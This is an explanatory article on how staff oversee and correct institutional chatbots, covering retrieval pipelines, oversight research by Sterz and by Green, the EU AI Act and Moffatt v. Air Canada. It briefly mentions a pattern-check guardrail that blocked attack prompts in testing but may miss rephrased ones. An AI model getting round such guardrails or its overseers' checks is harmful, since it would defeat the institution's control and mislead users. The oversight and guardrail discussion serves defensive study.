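# Human oversight of institutional chatbots: how staff check and correct AI answers in their own fields

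## How an institutional chatbot produces an answer and where staff can change it

An institutional chatbot is a system that an organisation runs to answer questions about its own rules, services and procedures. Universities use these chatbots for questions about fees, visas and exam dates, and governments use them for questions about benefits and taxes. In September 2026 the US government launched America.gov, which draws on more than 29,000 official sources, according to The News International's *US launches America.gov, an AI chatbot for navigating federal services* (2026). In Britain, the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) announced that GOV.UK Chat would open to all users of the GOV.UK app.

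The people who run an institutional chatbot are often not the people who can tell whether its answers are right. A central team looks after the software, its settings and its permissions, but the student accounts office knows whether a student who drops a course in late September gets any money back. The University of Notre Dame, in Indiana, sets out this split in *Working with AI Enablement*, its terms for departments that want a chatbot. The department judges whether answers are right and keeps the content current, while the central team deploys the chatbot and updates the platform and the model. Domain staff are the employees who know a subject in this way and usually do not run the software. What they can do about a wrong answer depends on how the software produced it.

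### Written replies and generated ones

Older chatbots match a question to a reply that somebody wrote in advance. Northwestern University built one for Canvas, its course-management site, and Patricia Goldweic and Victoria Getis described the work in EDUCAUSE Review in 2024. Support staff sorted six months of help requests into categories, which the developers used to build an "intent model", software that assigns each incoming question to a known type. After the pilot began in autumn 2018, a content team read transcripts and wrote new material. The team grew to four people, each spending about one day a month on the work. This is a lot of labour, but staff can easily fix a badly worded or outdated reply by finding the sentence and rewriting it.

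Hand-written replies are hard to maintain when one question has many right answers. At Korea University, the rules differ by department, year of admission and type of degree, and the replies for each case accumulate as policies change. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *hoBIT*, therefore rebuilt their college's advising chatbot around retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In RAG, software finds relevant passages in a collection of documents, and a language model uses them to write an answer. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. Because the answer isn't written in advance, staff can't edit a stored reply and have to change an earlier step in the process instead.

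Many products combine the two methods. The rebuilt hoBIT still uses stored replies for greetings and common questions, and generates answers only for the rest. Ocelot, a company that sells chatbots to colleges, describes a similar order in its manual, *Virtual Assistant*. The software first looks for a fixed answer, which is a reply that staff wrote or approved and that the chatbot gives whenever a question matches it. It generates an answer only if it finds no fixed one. If that also fails, the chatbot offers suggested links and videos, and after those an "I don't know" message, according to staff notes in Tulane University's *2 Ocelot* (2024). According to Microsoft's *Generative answers*, an institution using Copilot Studio can make generated text the main source of answers or a fallback for questions that no authored topic covers.

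In *Marcel*, Trienes, Derzhanskaia and colleagues (2025) worked with staff at Marburg University to draw up 36 common questions for its admissions chatbot, and linked them to the documents that answer them. The software matches a student's question to the nearest of the 36 and fetches the linked documents, but the model still writes the reply. The team measured the search by mean reciprocal rank, which gives a question 1 point if the first relevant document is at the top of the results, 1/2 if it is second and 1/3 if it is third, then averages over all questions. In a test built from students' emails, the baseline search scored 0.40 and the search with curated questions scored 0.70. Staff can thus steer what the model reads without writing its replies, though someone has to maintain the list.

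Anyone looking at a wrong answer first needs to know whether it was generated. Ocelot puts a "GenAI" badge on generated answers in its logs. Ocelot's *Creating and Editing a Knowledge Base Question* explains that the button for editing a response does not appear for these answers.

### One question through the system

Take the question "Can I still get a tuition refund?" and an imaginary university whose student accounts page gives 15 September as the last day for a full refund. (All dates in this example are invented.)

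Before a student types anything, software cuts the university's knowledge base, which is all the pages, documents and fixed answers the chatbot may draw from, into passages and stores them in a searchable index. Knowledge bases vary widely in size. The Government Digital Service's *DSIT*, an October 2025 public record of how GOV.UK Chat works, describes a collection of more than 700,000 pages. Filters remove documents that are likely to hold personal data or are otherwise unsuitable, leaving about 100,000, which the software splits at their headings into roughly 700,000 passages. In *Unjamming Deferrals*, Farinas, Garcia and colleagues (2026) describe a much smaller system, a chatbot they built at MacEwan University in Canada to explain exam deferrals. Its passages are about 1,500 characters long and overlap by 100 characters so that cutting the text disrupts the meaning less.

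At this stage, domain staff can rewrite the source page or ask for pages to be added to or removed from the index. The model may see one passage without those around it, so "The deadline is 15 September" is useless if the words "full refund" are in the paragraph above. For this reason, Notre Dame's *Build it well* asks departments to make each section understandable on its own. A rewritten page can affect answers only once it reaches the index, and systems differ in how that happens.

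The student now sends the question, and the software filters it. GOV.UK Chat rejects any question that contains a phone number, an email address or a card number, which it detects by the pattern of characters. A language model then sorts the remaining questions into categories such as greetings, requests for advice and questions that published guidance can answer. The permitted scope takes effect at this step. The University of Liverpool's *Bringing AI to campus* (2025) describes a set reply for questions outside the university's affairs. The refund question is harder to classify, because a student who asks "Can I" may want to know the rule or may want a decision on their own account. Notre Dame wants questions about a person's own records to go to a human, a step known as escalation. A sensible scope for refunds would let the chatbot explain the deadline and pass the individual case to the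 student accounts office.

If the university has a fixed reply about refunds and the question matches it, a system like Ocelot's shows that reply and stops here. Staff can set an expiry date for a fixed reply, which is useful when it mentions a deadline. When a customised version of one of Ocelot's library replies expires, the original comes back, so someone should read the original before then.

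Without a match, the software searches the index. A separate model turns the question into an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It has done the same for every passage. In the MacEwan system, the software compares the question's list *q* with a passage's list *p* by their cosine similarity,

cos(*q*, *p*) = (*q* · *p*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*p*‖),

which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. This is how "tuition refund" can find a passage headed "Return of fees after withdrawal". The MacEwan software keeps the six best passages that score above 0.3. In practice the threshold excluded nothing, since the lowest score that Farinas and colleagues observed was 0.505. Every question that reached the search brought back six passages, whether or not they held the answer. Similarity in meaning is also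 no guide to date, and last year's refund page resembles this year's very closely. To counter this, the Government Digital Service re-ranks its results with weights for each type of document, which favour more current material.

The model receives the passages together with the student's question and the system instructions, which set out how to answer, what to refuse and when to ask for more detail. At MacEwan, these instructions restrict the model to the supplied material and forbid speculation. Because the instructions apply to every generated answer, they have a powerful effect and are a poor place for a detail such as one department's refund date.

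The model then writes an answer from the passages the search has found. It may copy the date correctly, drop a condition, or add something that no passage contains. Students who ask the same question will get differently worded answers. The Open Data Institute, a British research body, put more than 22,000 prompts about public services to general-purpose models and compared the replies with official sources. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports that many answers were correct but some were plainly wrong. One reply, for example, wrongly stated that a court order was essential for adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate. Newer models have since overtaken the ones tested, and the institution can switch to a better model, but the answer will still depend on what the search finds. Even a better model cannot supply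 a refund deadline that the university changed last week and has not published.

Before the student sees a draft answer, it may be checked by a guardrail, which automatically blocks questions or answers that break set rules. GOV.UK Chat passes each draft through a language model again to look for unsuitable advice, language or tone. A check on tone won't catch a wrong date in a polite answer. Guardrails on questions also have limits. MacEwan's pattern check blocked all four of the hardest attacks in its test, but Farinas and colleagues warn that it may miss rephrased ones.

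Finally, the student gets the answer with links to the pages it is based on. The links let the student check the answer and give domain staff the quickest clue to a fault. Ocelot's *Steps For Launching Automatic Content Generation* tells staff to look at the links whenever an answer is wrong. They should add the best page to the sources if it is missing from the list, or flag the question for the company if the right page is already there.

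| What people can change | What the change affects | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Source page | Every answer that draws on the page, and everyone who reads the page itself | Student accounts publishes this year's deadline |
| Index | Which passages the search can find, for any question | The central team removes last year's fee schedule |
| Fixed answer | Only the questions that match it | Student accounts approves one reply about refunds |
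| Permitted scope | Which kinds of question get an answer at all | Individual refund cases go to a person |
| System instructions | How the model writes every generated answer | The model must name the term along with any deadline |
| Guardrail | Which questions and drafts the software blocks | The software blocks any draft that promises a payment |
| Model | Every step that uses it, which in GOV.UK Chat includes sorting questions and checking drafts | The central team tries a new model on old refund questions before switching |

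### Invented answers and outdated pages

If the chatbot wrongly gives the refund deadline as 30 September, the model may have used the correct page but produced a date that isn't on it, or it may have accurately repeated the deadline from last year's page. The student can't tell from the answer which error occurred.

People often use the word "hallucination" for both. The Government Digital Service's *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) defines it as any response that presents incorrect information as fact, and Notre Dame's *FAQ and glossary* is similarly broad. The narrower definition in *When Failures Propagate* (2026), a study of how RAG systems go wrong, is more helpful to someone who has to repair the answer. The study defines a hallucination as a claim that the retrieved evidence does not support, and treats stale evidence as a retrieval fault.

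*AskALCF* (Jiang, Keceli and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a support chatbot for supercomputer users at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, and scores faithfulness and correctness separately. The faithfulness score is the share of an answer's claims that are supported by the passages shown to the model. The correctness score is the share supported by evidence from a new search on each claim. The invented date of 30 September fails on faithfulness, while the outdated one passes. The outdated date also passes on correctness if the new search finds only the same old page, in which case a person who knows the current rule has to catch the error.

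The MacEwan results show that a chatbot's answers can be faithful to its documents without being fully correct. Three people scored its answers to 43 questions from 0 to 2. The average was 1.63 for staying within the documents and 1.24 for correctness. On the ten questions about exam deferral, it scored a perfect 2 for faithfulness but only 1.37 for correctness. The test was short, used a small model and did not examine old pages, so the gap does not measure how common such pages are. All three raters agreed on 90% of the faithfulness scores but only 56% of the correctness scores. Comparing an answer with a passage is fairly mechanical, whereas deciding whether it is right takes judgement about the subject.

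To correct the outdated answer, staff update or remove the old page. Stricter instructions to follow the sources would only make the model repeat the old date more reliably. With the invented answer, the page is already right and editing it may not help, so staff have to work out whether to change the instructions, change the model or add a fixed answer. Contradictory pages are a less clear-cut case. In Ocelot's example, one page requires a signature by hand and another allows an electronic one. An answer drawn from either page is faithful to its source, and only the department can decide which page to remove.

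### Before release, after release, or at the settings

Review before release means that a person approves or edits each answer before the user sees it. At Argonne, software drafts replies to problem reports that arrive by email, and support staff must approve each reply before it is sent. The laboratory's web chat, where people expect an immediate response, has no such review. Ocelot's customers also cannot correct a generated answer before it appears. The closest alternative is a fixed answer, which staff approve once and the chatbot repeats to everyone whose question matches.

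In review after release, a person checks answers that users have already received, usually a sample of them. Notre Dame's *Test, launch and maintain* asks departments to read the conversation logs every week for the first month and monthly after that. Marburg's administrators can open whole conversations and users' ratings. This review can protect the next student who asks about refunds, but a student who has already read the wrong date may have acted on it.

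A person can also control the chatbot's settings by deciding what it may cover, which sources it draws on and what instructions the model receives. They may do this without reading any particular answer. At GOV.UK Chat the central team does this, and the Government Digital Service rules out fixes for single questions because every change has to work across all of the site's guidance. A department that spots a wrong answer about its own rules can still rewrite its page.

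These positions are compatible, and how much to rely on each depends on the stakes and the staff available. GOV.UK Chat's experts examine logged answers afterwards, but the "Human review" section of the Government Digital Service's 2025 record mentions only users, who are encouraged to check the linked pages. Users who do so can catch an answer that departs from its source, but they are unlikely to notice that the source is a year old.

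## What makes human oversight meaningful, in law and in research

Adding a human reviewer does not by itself stop wrong answers. A university might ask a clerk in the registrar's office to approve its chatbot's answers about dropping courses before students see them, and she might click "approve" several hundred times a week. Her approvals may protect students, or they may only let the university say that a person checks every answer.

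In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), a team of computer scientists, philosophers, psychologists and lawyers, set out conditions for effective oversight. They take the purpose of oversight to be mainly reducing risk. They conclude that an overseer is effective if and only if she has four things, all needed to reduce risk reliably: causal power (some action available to her would avert the risk), epistemic access (she knows when to take that action), self-control (she is able to take it) and fitting intentions (she wants to take it).

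### The four conditions at the registrar's desk

Causal power means the overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. The clerk has it if her rejection stops a draft, but not if the software sends every draft after ten minutes whether or not she has read it. Sterz and colleagues call such a control a "pseudo-option" and give a broken stop button as an example. How much power a person needs varies with the job. For a tool that assesses university applications, they think it might be enough for the overseer to disregard a recommendation and report the fault to the supplier. Likewise, the clerk doesn't need access to the system instructions. But if an old web page caused the error, rewriting the draft helps only one student, and the same wrong date will keep appearing in new drafts until somebody acts on her report and corrects the page.

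The clerk also needs epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the situation in which she has to decide: what the system is doing, what could go wrong, what she can do about it and what would follow. A draft that reads "You can drop a course without penalty until 12 November" may be right for a full-term course and wrong for one that lasts six weeks. To catch this error, the clerk must know the rule and see both the student's whole question and the passages the model used to write its answer.

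The order in which the clerk sees the draft and the date also matters. People who read a machine's output first tend to notice the evidence that agrees with it. Sterz and colleagues discuss asking overseers to form their own view first, which seems to partly counter this effect, although people like the system less. The clerk would have to look up the date before opening the draft, which would use up much of the time the chatbot was meant to save.

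Self-control is the ability to choose any of the available actions and carry it through. Sterz and colleagues also include attention. If watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, the oversight fails. A clerk who has just approved ninety correct answers in a row is in a similar position. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) therefore connects self-control to the design of the job, which should be stimulating and leave the overseer some autonomy.

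Finally, the clerk must intend to prevent harm, while giving proper weight to other interests. Sterz and colleagues describe a racist who oversees university admissions and overturns high rankings for people of colour. More ordinary conflicts can also weaken an overseer's intentions. If the clerk's manager judges her by how many drafts she clears an hour, she has a reason not to look closely. Having to justify her decisions could make her more careful, but if only rejections need a written report, she has a reason to approve whatever she is unsure about.

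Sterz and colleagues point out that the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility. So a clerk who could not stop an answer, or could not have known it was wrong, is not morally responsible for it, even if the log shows that she approved it. They caution that legal responsibility may follow different rules. Overseers seem to feel the difference. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), which ended in a drone crash, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash.

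Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and deliberately let the context determine how much knowledge or power is enough. Their list of conditions is therefore more useful for identifying oversight that exists in name only than for confirming that oversight is good.

### Green's case against human oversight policies

A more basic objection is that people cannot oversee algorithms effectively even under good conditions. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, fourteen emphasise human discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely. These seven broadly agree that overseers must be able to override the system, understand how it works and avoid depending on it.

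Green argues that none of these requirements reliably improves outcomes. People often show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, even after training and explicit instructions to verify. Explanations can make people trust wrong advice more. Police in London judged the matches of a live facial recognition system to be correct at three times the true rate. Overriding algorithms does not reliably improve outcomes either. Judges in several parts of the United States frequently overrode algorithmic recommendations to release defendants before trial, which raised detention rates.

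If overseers cannot catch the errors, a human oversight policy can do harm. It reassures the public, so an institution can adopt a system it would otherwise have had to repair or abandon, and it shifts blame to the most junior person involved. Green gives the example of a Black man whom Detroit police wrongly arrested after a false facial recognition match. The suppliers blamed the human operators, and the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, although he had admitted the system was wrong 96% of the time.

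A university could make the same mistake on a smaller scale if it knew that its chatbot often got the dates for dropping courses wrong and responded by having the clerk check its answers. By Green's reasoning, the university should improve the chatbot until it no longer needs constant correction, or stop using it for that subject. Adding the clerk only makes it easier to keep a bad system and gives the university somebody to blame.

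### Replies, and checks on the overseers

Green's evidence applies only partly to chatbots. Much of it concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again, which nobody can check when the decision is due, whereas the clerk can look up a deadline. Green also argues that overseers face an impossible task because institutions adopt algorithms for their greater accuracy, then ask less accurate people to supervise them. A university is more likely to adopt a chatbot because it answers at midnight than because it knows the rules better than the registrar. These differences make the clerk's task easier, but she can still trust a fluent draft too readily. She also can't always settle whether an answer is correct by looking it up, as the disagreements among MacEwan University's raters suggest.

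He also uses "oversight" narrowly, to mean human judgement at the moment when an algorithm produces a particular prediction or decision. For a chatbot, this means reviewing an answer before it is released. His argument applies less directly to staff who read a sample of old conversations or keep the source pages up to date, though they too can miss errors.

Sterz and colleagues reply to critics of oversight that the evidence is mixed, since human operators have caught machine errors in some studies, and they warn against dismissing oversight before anyone has established what would make it effective. Even Green cites an evaluation of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the tool's errors. He accepts that better design could help, such as having people make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's. But he doubts that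 it could help enough, and adds that better oversight of an unjust system makes the system harder to challenge. This last objection is much weaker for a chatbot that explains how to drop a course than for facial recognition, where it is powerful.

Green's most useful idea for an institution is his replacement for blanket oversight rules, which he calls institutional oversight. In the first of its two stages, the agency must justify in writing that an algorithm suits the decision at all. The more a decision depends on individual discretion, or the less trustworthy the algorithm, the smaller the algorithm's role should be. For example, a person should decide whether to let a bereaved student drop a course after the deadline, because that requires a great deal of discretion, whereas stating a published deadline requires little.

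If the agency still wants people and software to work together, it must produce evidence that people can provide the oversight expected of them. Green proposes laboratory experiments with members of the public, then with practitioners, and continued monitoring after launch. The registrar could run a small version by mixing drafts with known errors into a batch of correct ones and counting how many the clerk catches. Her rejection rate alone would not be enough, because a rate near zero could mean either a very good chatbot or an inattentive clerk.

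In the second stage, the public or a democratically accountable body reviews the agency's report and must approve it before the agency uses the algorithm. Green bases this on Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval for surveillance technology. He intends the procedure for high-stakes uses, so it would be excessive for a chatbot that gives library opening hours. For a chatbot that answers questions about visas or expulsion, a university could assign the review to its academic senate. The senate might approve the report without scrutiny, just as a clerk might approve a draft, so the value of its review depends heavily on the quality of the test results it receives.

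### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight compulsory for AI systems it classes as high-risk. It distinguishes a system's provider from its deployer. The provider is broadly the organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and releases it under its own name. The deployer uses the system in its work, and one university can be both. The EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, softening one of the duties that matter here and postponing others.

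| Provision | Duty | Who must comply | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 4 | Support the development of staff's AI literacy | Providers and deployers of AI systems generally | Since February 2025, with softer wording since 27 July 2026 |
| Article 50(1) | Make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system | Providers of systems that interact directly with people | Since 2 August 2026 |
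| Article 14 | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively | Providers of high-risk systems | From 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III |
| Article 26 | Assign suitable overseers, monitor the system and suspend it if it presents a risk | Deployers of high-risk systems | From 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III |

The amendments did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must enable overseers, as appropriate and proportionate, to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, though awareness may not help much if, as Green reports, the bias persists despite explicit warnings. Sterz and colleagues find three of their four conditions reflected in the article, but see little direct equivalent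 for the fourth, fitting intentions. They also note that the list of what overseers must understand covers the system's output but not its input. In the clerk's case, the input includes the student's question and the retrieved passages, and she can hardly judge a draft without them.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Deployers must also keep any automatic system logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. They decide how to organise their staff. The article sets no minimum hours, and neither it nor Article 14 requires an institution to measure how many errors its overseers catch. Article 14 specifies a number of people only for remote biometric identification, where at least two must separately confirm a match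 before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

Most institutional chatbots fall outside these two articles because they explain rules, which is not one of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III. The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* includes among the high-risk uses systems intended to determine access or admission or to assign people to institutions. Its *Essential Services* covers systems that evaluate whether someone is eligible for essential public benefits. A chatbot that explains how to apply for a place or a benefit does none of these things.

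The boundary is less clear when a chatbot applies the rules to one person. The European Commission gives the example of a system that identifies people who need preventive care without deciding whether they are eligible for it. Such a system is not high-risk, provided that nobody uses its results to prioritise or exclude people or otherwise influence their access. By analogy, a chatbot could list the conditions for a public housing benefit without becoming high-risk. If it asked a person for her income and told her that she did not qualify, it would come close to evaluating eligibility, and closer still if the benefits office used the result to sort applications.

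The Act exempts some listed uses that pose no significant risk, but the provider must document that assessment, and systems that profile people do not qualify. The Commission has also drafted guidelines on what the category covers and consulted on them until 23 June 2026, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* (2026).

An institution whose chatbot is high-risk may have longer to comply than the table shows. The high-risk rules generally apply to systems already in use before 2 December 2027 only if their design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes.

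Articles 4 and 50 apply to ordinary information chatbots because they don't depend on the high-risk label. The original Article 4 obliged organisations to ensure that their staff were AI literate, with the skills to make informed decisions about AI. Since the amendment, organisations need only take measures to support that literacy, and don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The university should therefore offer the clerk some training suited to her work, but the article doesn't require it to verify that she can spot a wrong answer.

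Article 50(1) requires that users be told they are dealing with a machine. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act* names chatbots among the systems covered. The 2026 amendments gave some providers more time to mark AI-generated content, but not to meet this duty, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. The duty does not apply where it is obvious that the user is dealing with a machine, an exception the Commission's guidelines interpret narrowly, according to *Part 1 AI Act Articles 50(1) and 50(2) transparency obligations* by the law firm William Fry.

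### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The AI Act's duties concern design, staffing and disclosure. Whether an institution must pay for the consequences of a wrong answer is a separate question. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian case decided by the Civil Resolution Tribunal, shows how a claim can succeed. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply also linked to the airline's bereavement page, which stated that customers could not apply after travelling.

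Moffatt bought a flight from Vancouver to Toronto for CA$794.98 and a return flight for CA$845.38, and applied for the reduction on 17 November. The airline refused. In February 2023, after Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chatbot's reply, an Air Canada representative admitted that the reply contained "misleading words" and wrote that the company had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot.

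Air Canada gave three reasons why it should not pay. It argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. It pointed out that the correct policy was on the linked page. It also relied on terms in its tariff, the contract that governs its fares.

Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, treated it as a claim of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed him a duty of care, that the information was untrue or misleading, that the company had been negligent in giving it, and that he had reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result. Rivers found that Air Canada owed the duty because it was a service provider and Moffatt was its customer. He took the first defence to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable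 submission". He found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the company was responsible for everything on the site.

The link did not help the airline either. Air Canada had not explained why customers should trust the bereavement page more than the chatbot, or why they should have to check one part of its website against another. The tariff defence failed because the company never supplied the relevant terms. Rivers awarded $650.88 in damages, which with interest and fees came to $812.02. (Two slips of addition, of $10 each, left the damages $20 below what his own figures give.)

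The second defence is the more instructive for institutions. A link to the source is still useful to a careful student, but Air Canada's link did not excuse the wrong answer that contained it. The decision is less useful for judging how much staff checking would have been enough, because Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate but did not describe what such care would have involved. The airline would at least have had an argument if it could have shown that someone who knew the fare rules regularly tested the answers.

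The case carries limited weight as precedent. The Civil Resolution Tribunal handles small claims in British Columbia, and Business Law Today notes that its ruling is not a court decision. Rivers decided the case on written submissions from a claimant without a lawyer and an airline represented by an employee. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a mailing list for legal scholars, Hedley (2024) called the ruling a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis, though he expected many similar cases. In a 2024 commentary, *Moffatt v Air Canada a misrepresentation by an AI chatbot*, the lawyer Barry Sookman saw it as a small step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. Air Canada gave no evidence of how its chatbot worked, so the ruling does not depend on whether a language model generated the reply or an employee had written it in advance.

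It is also uncertain how far the reasoning extends beyond businesses. Rivers based the duty of care on a commercial relationship. A student who pays tuition may be in a similar position, but someone who asks a government chatbot about a benefit has bought nothing, so the duty would need another basis.

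## Deciding who may change which answers

Correcting the reply that misled Jake Moffatt required someone at Air Canada who knew the bereavement rule and someone with permission to change the chatbot. Institutions do not always name either person. The University of Oxford's *University chatbot governance* calls for periodic reviews of chatbots' knowledge bases and a way for users to report problems, but does not assign anyone to edit the answers or approve the edits.

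An institution can start by naming an answer owner for each subject, the person or department responsible for the accuracy of the chatbot's answers on it. It then has to decide whether owners may change answers directly, must ask someone else to, or only approve changes that others propose.

### Departments that edit their own answers

Ocelot supplies colleges with a general library of prewritten questions and answers, and staff can replace the library's answers with their own. The average department has about 200 custom questions, including rewritten library answers, according to Ocelot's *Editing the Knowledge Base FAQs* (2024). A rewritten library answer goes live about 15 minutes after staff save it, according to *Reviewing and Updating the Ocelot Chat Bot Knowledge Base*, a 2023 guide for staff who use the product.

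New questions take longer because Ocelot allows its moderators three to four business days to check them first. The moderators test whether a question conflicts with existing ones and add other phrasings so that the software recognises it. Ocelot states that they do not review the responses, so if a financial aid officer types the wrong month into a reply, no one outside her office is likely to catch the mistake before students see it.

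Editing a library reply also changes who is responsible for keeping it current. An Ocelot committee keeps the library in line with higher education rules, but it does not monitor clients' own versions. If an aid office edits a library reply just to add its phone number, the office becomes responsible for the whole reply, including any sentence on federal rules. When those rules change, the committee will update the original but not the college's copy.

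This arrangement is also weak on consistency because each department sees mainly its own answers. Accountability depends on what the software records. Ocelot's list of submitted questions has a field for the last person to edit each one, but it often reads "Ocelot" because a moderator handled the question after the department did. Anyone investigating a wrong reply needs to know who decided on its content, and that may not be the last editor.

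### Requests that other staff carry out

Grand Rapids Community College, in Michigan, requires more steps to fix a fault. Under its *Add/Update/Remove Knowledge to Chatbot*, authorised staff submit a request describing what to add, modify or remove. Designated approvers in the department must agree before anyone makes the change.

This way, a second person who knows the subject reads the correction before students do, and the college has a written request to go back to if the new answer is also wrong. If one team makes all the changes, it can keep the wording consistent and may notice that two departments have made conflicting requests.

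Requiring approval delays corrections. The wrong answer stays live until the approver has read the request and somebody has acted on it, and approvals take up staff time. Mistakes can also enter when one person hands the change to another. Suppose an approver agrees to "the end of the second week of term" and the person making the change looks up the date in the wrong calendar. The chatbot will then give the wrong date, even though the request and the approval were correct. The department should therefore ask the chatbot the question again after the change. A slow queue may also discourage staff from reporting small faults, in which case the college's records would show only the changes that somebody thought worth requesting.

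### Departments that edit only their pages

British government departments can change the material GOV.UK Chat works from, but not the chatbot itself. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's transparency record, *GOV.UK Chat*, describes an administration tool that only the GOV.UK AI Team can open. The team uses it to view the system's performance and answer quality, and to spot malicious use. The system logs all access for audit. Only team members with permission can access stored questions and answers.

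Departments can still change the chatbot's answers quickly by editing their own pages. Whenever someone publishes or updates a page, the publishing software sends a copy to the index. This helps consistency, because people who read the guidance on a benefit and people who ask the chatbot about it rely on the same text. Responsibility is also clear, at least on paper. The department is responsible for its page, and the record lists the Director of Products and Services as the chatbot's senior owner.

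A wrong answer is harder to correct when the department's page is already right, because the department knows the rule but cannot see the conversation or change the chatbot's settings, while the central team can do both but may not know the rule. Sterz and colleagues would say that each has part of what effective oversight requires, since the department has the knowledge and the central team has most of the causal power. Unless the central team regularly passes on questions that the chatbot answered badly, a department may never learn that the chatbot is leading people to misread its guidance. A careless edit to a page also spreads faster than it used to, because it now affects the chatbot's answers as well.

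DSIT published the record on 7 October 2025, when GOV.UK Chat was in a four-week test with at most 2,000 users. The record lists no later update, and the permissions may have changed since the service opened more widely.

### An owner's approval for every change

The strictest of these arrangements is at Argonne National Laboratory's computing facility. Its software diagnoses failed answers and drafts additions to the knowledge base. A reviewer either rejects a draft or turns it into a pull request, a formal proposal to change stored files. The facility then applies a CODEOWNERS rule, named after the file where programmers list who must approve changes to each part of a project. The software's account cannot put its own proposals into effect, so every change to the knowledge base needs an owner's approval.

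Jiang and colleagues record reviewers' decisions about failed answers in an append-only store, where people can add entries but not change earlier ones. Reviewers can accept the software's diagnosis, correct it with a written explanation or set the case aside. If nobody responds, the item stays marked "uncertain" and is never counted as agreement. This rule is valuable in any approval system because a busy owner's silence would otherwise look like consent.

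Accountability is very strong under this arrangement, but there is no evidence yet on speed or on the quality of approved changes. Jiang and colleagues report that no drafted change had passed the owners' review and reached the live chatbot. The project is young, so this does not show that the owners are slow, but it does show the arrangement's characteristic risk that a wrong answer can stay live while its correction waits for approval. The owner may also approve a passage that is correct by itself but conflicts with one on somebody else's page.

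Most institutions should probably combine these arrangements. How strict to be depends mainly on how many answers a change can affect and whether the person making it would notice any damage. A department can safely edit a fixed answer about its own opening hours, but a change to the system instructions needs wider agreement. If the central team responded to a wrong exam date by telling the model never to give dates, students would also stop getting the refund deadline, even though the student accounts office had kept it correct. The central team should make changes to the system instructions, but only after the owners of the affected answers have had a chance to object.

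### Shared questions and departed owners

Some questions belong to more than one department. At an imaginary university, a student asks how many credits she needs to be full-time. The registrar says 12. The visa office also says 12, with no more than one online course, and the financial aid office counts only courses that her degree requires. Each answer is right for that office's purposes, but a student who gets only the registrar's answer could lose her grant.

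None of the four arrangements prevents this. Departments that edit directly may each write a correct reply, and the software will match the question to one of them. Ocelot's moderators look for overlapping questions and combine or adjust them to help the software match questions, but they do not review what the replies say. An approver at Grand Rapids or an owner at Argonne sees the proposed change, which may not show that another office has a different rule. On GOV.UK, two departments can each keep an accurate page, and the search selects between them.

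The university could give the question a single owner, say the registrar, and require the other two offices to approve the parts that concern them. The chatbot would then ask the student why she wants to know, or state all three rules. If two offices actually disagree, giving different versions of the same rule, whoever has authority over that rule needs to decide. Until then, the chatbot should send the question to a person.

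When an answer's owner leaves, corrections stop if every change needs that person's approval, and if no change does, old answers stay live with nobody feeling responsible for them. Ocelot's software lets staff set a review date for a reply and, according to the 2023 guide, emails users with administrator permission 30 days beforehand. The reminder is therefore sent even if the author has left, but it may reach someone who knows the software but not the subject, and who can approve the reply unchanged. It is safer to assign ownership to a post, with a deputy, and to make handing over answers part of leaving the job. An expiry date is no substitute for an owner, because when the college's reply expires, it is replaced by Ocelot's original, which the college did not write.

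### Answers that a vendor supplies or changes

Vendor-written answers let one specialist team correct a reply for hundreds of colleges when a federal rule changes. According to the guide, Ocelot continually changes its library in response to new regulations, industry trends and clients' submissions. But the college gives those replies under its own name without having approved them. Reading them all in advance is also difficult, because Ocelot treats the library as proprietary and lets clients export only its top 25 questions. Staff can search the rest in the administration tool.

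The vendor also decides which topics it will monitor. Ocelot's committee does not monitor state higher education policies or human resources questions. A college whose state runs its own grant programme therefore needs an answer owner for that programme, even if the library appears complete.

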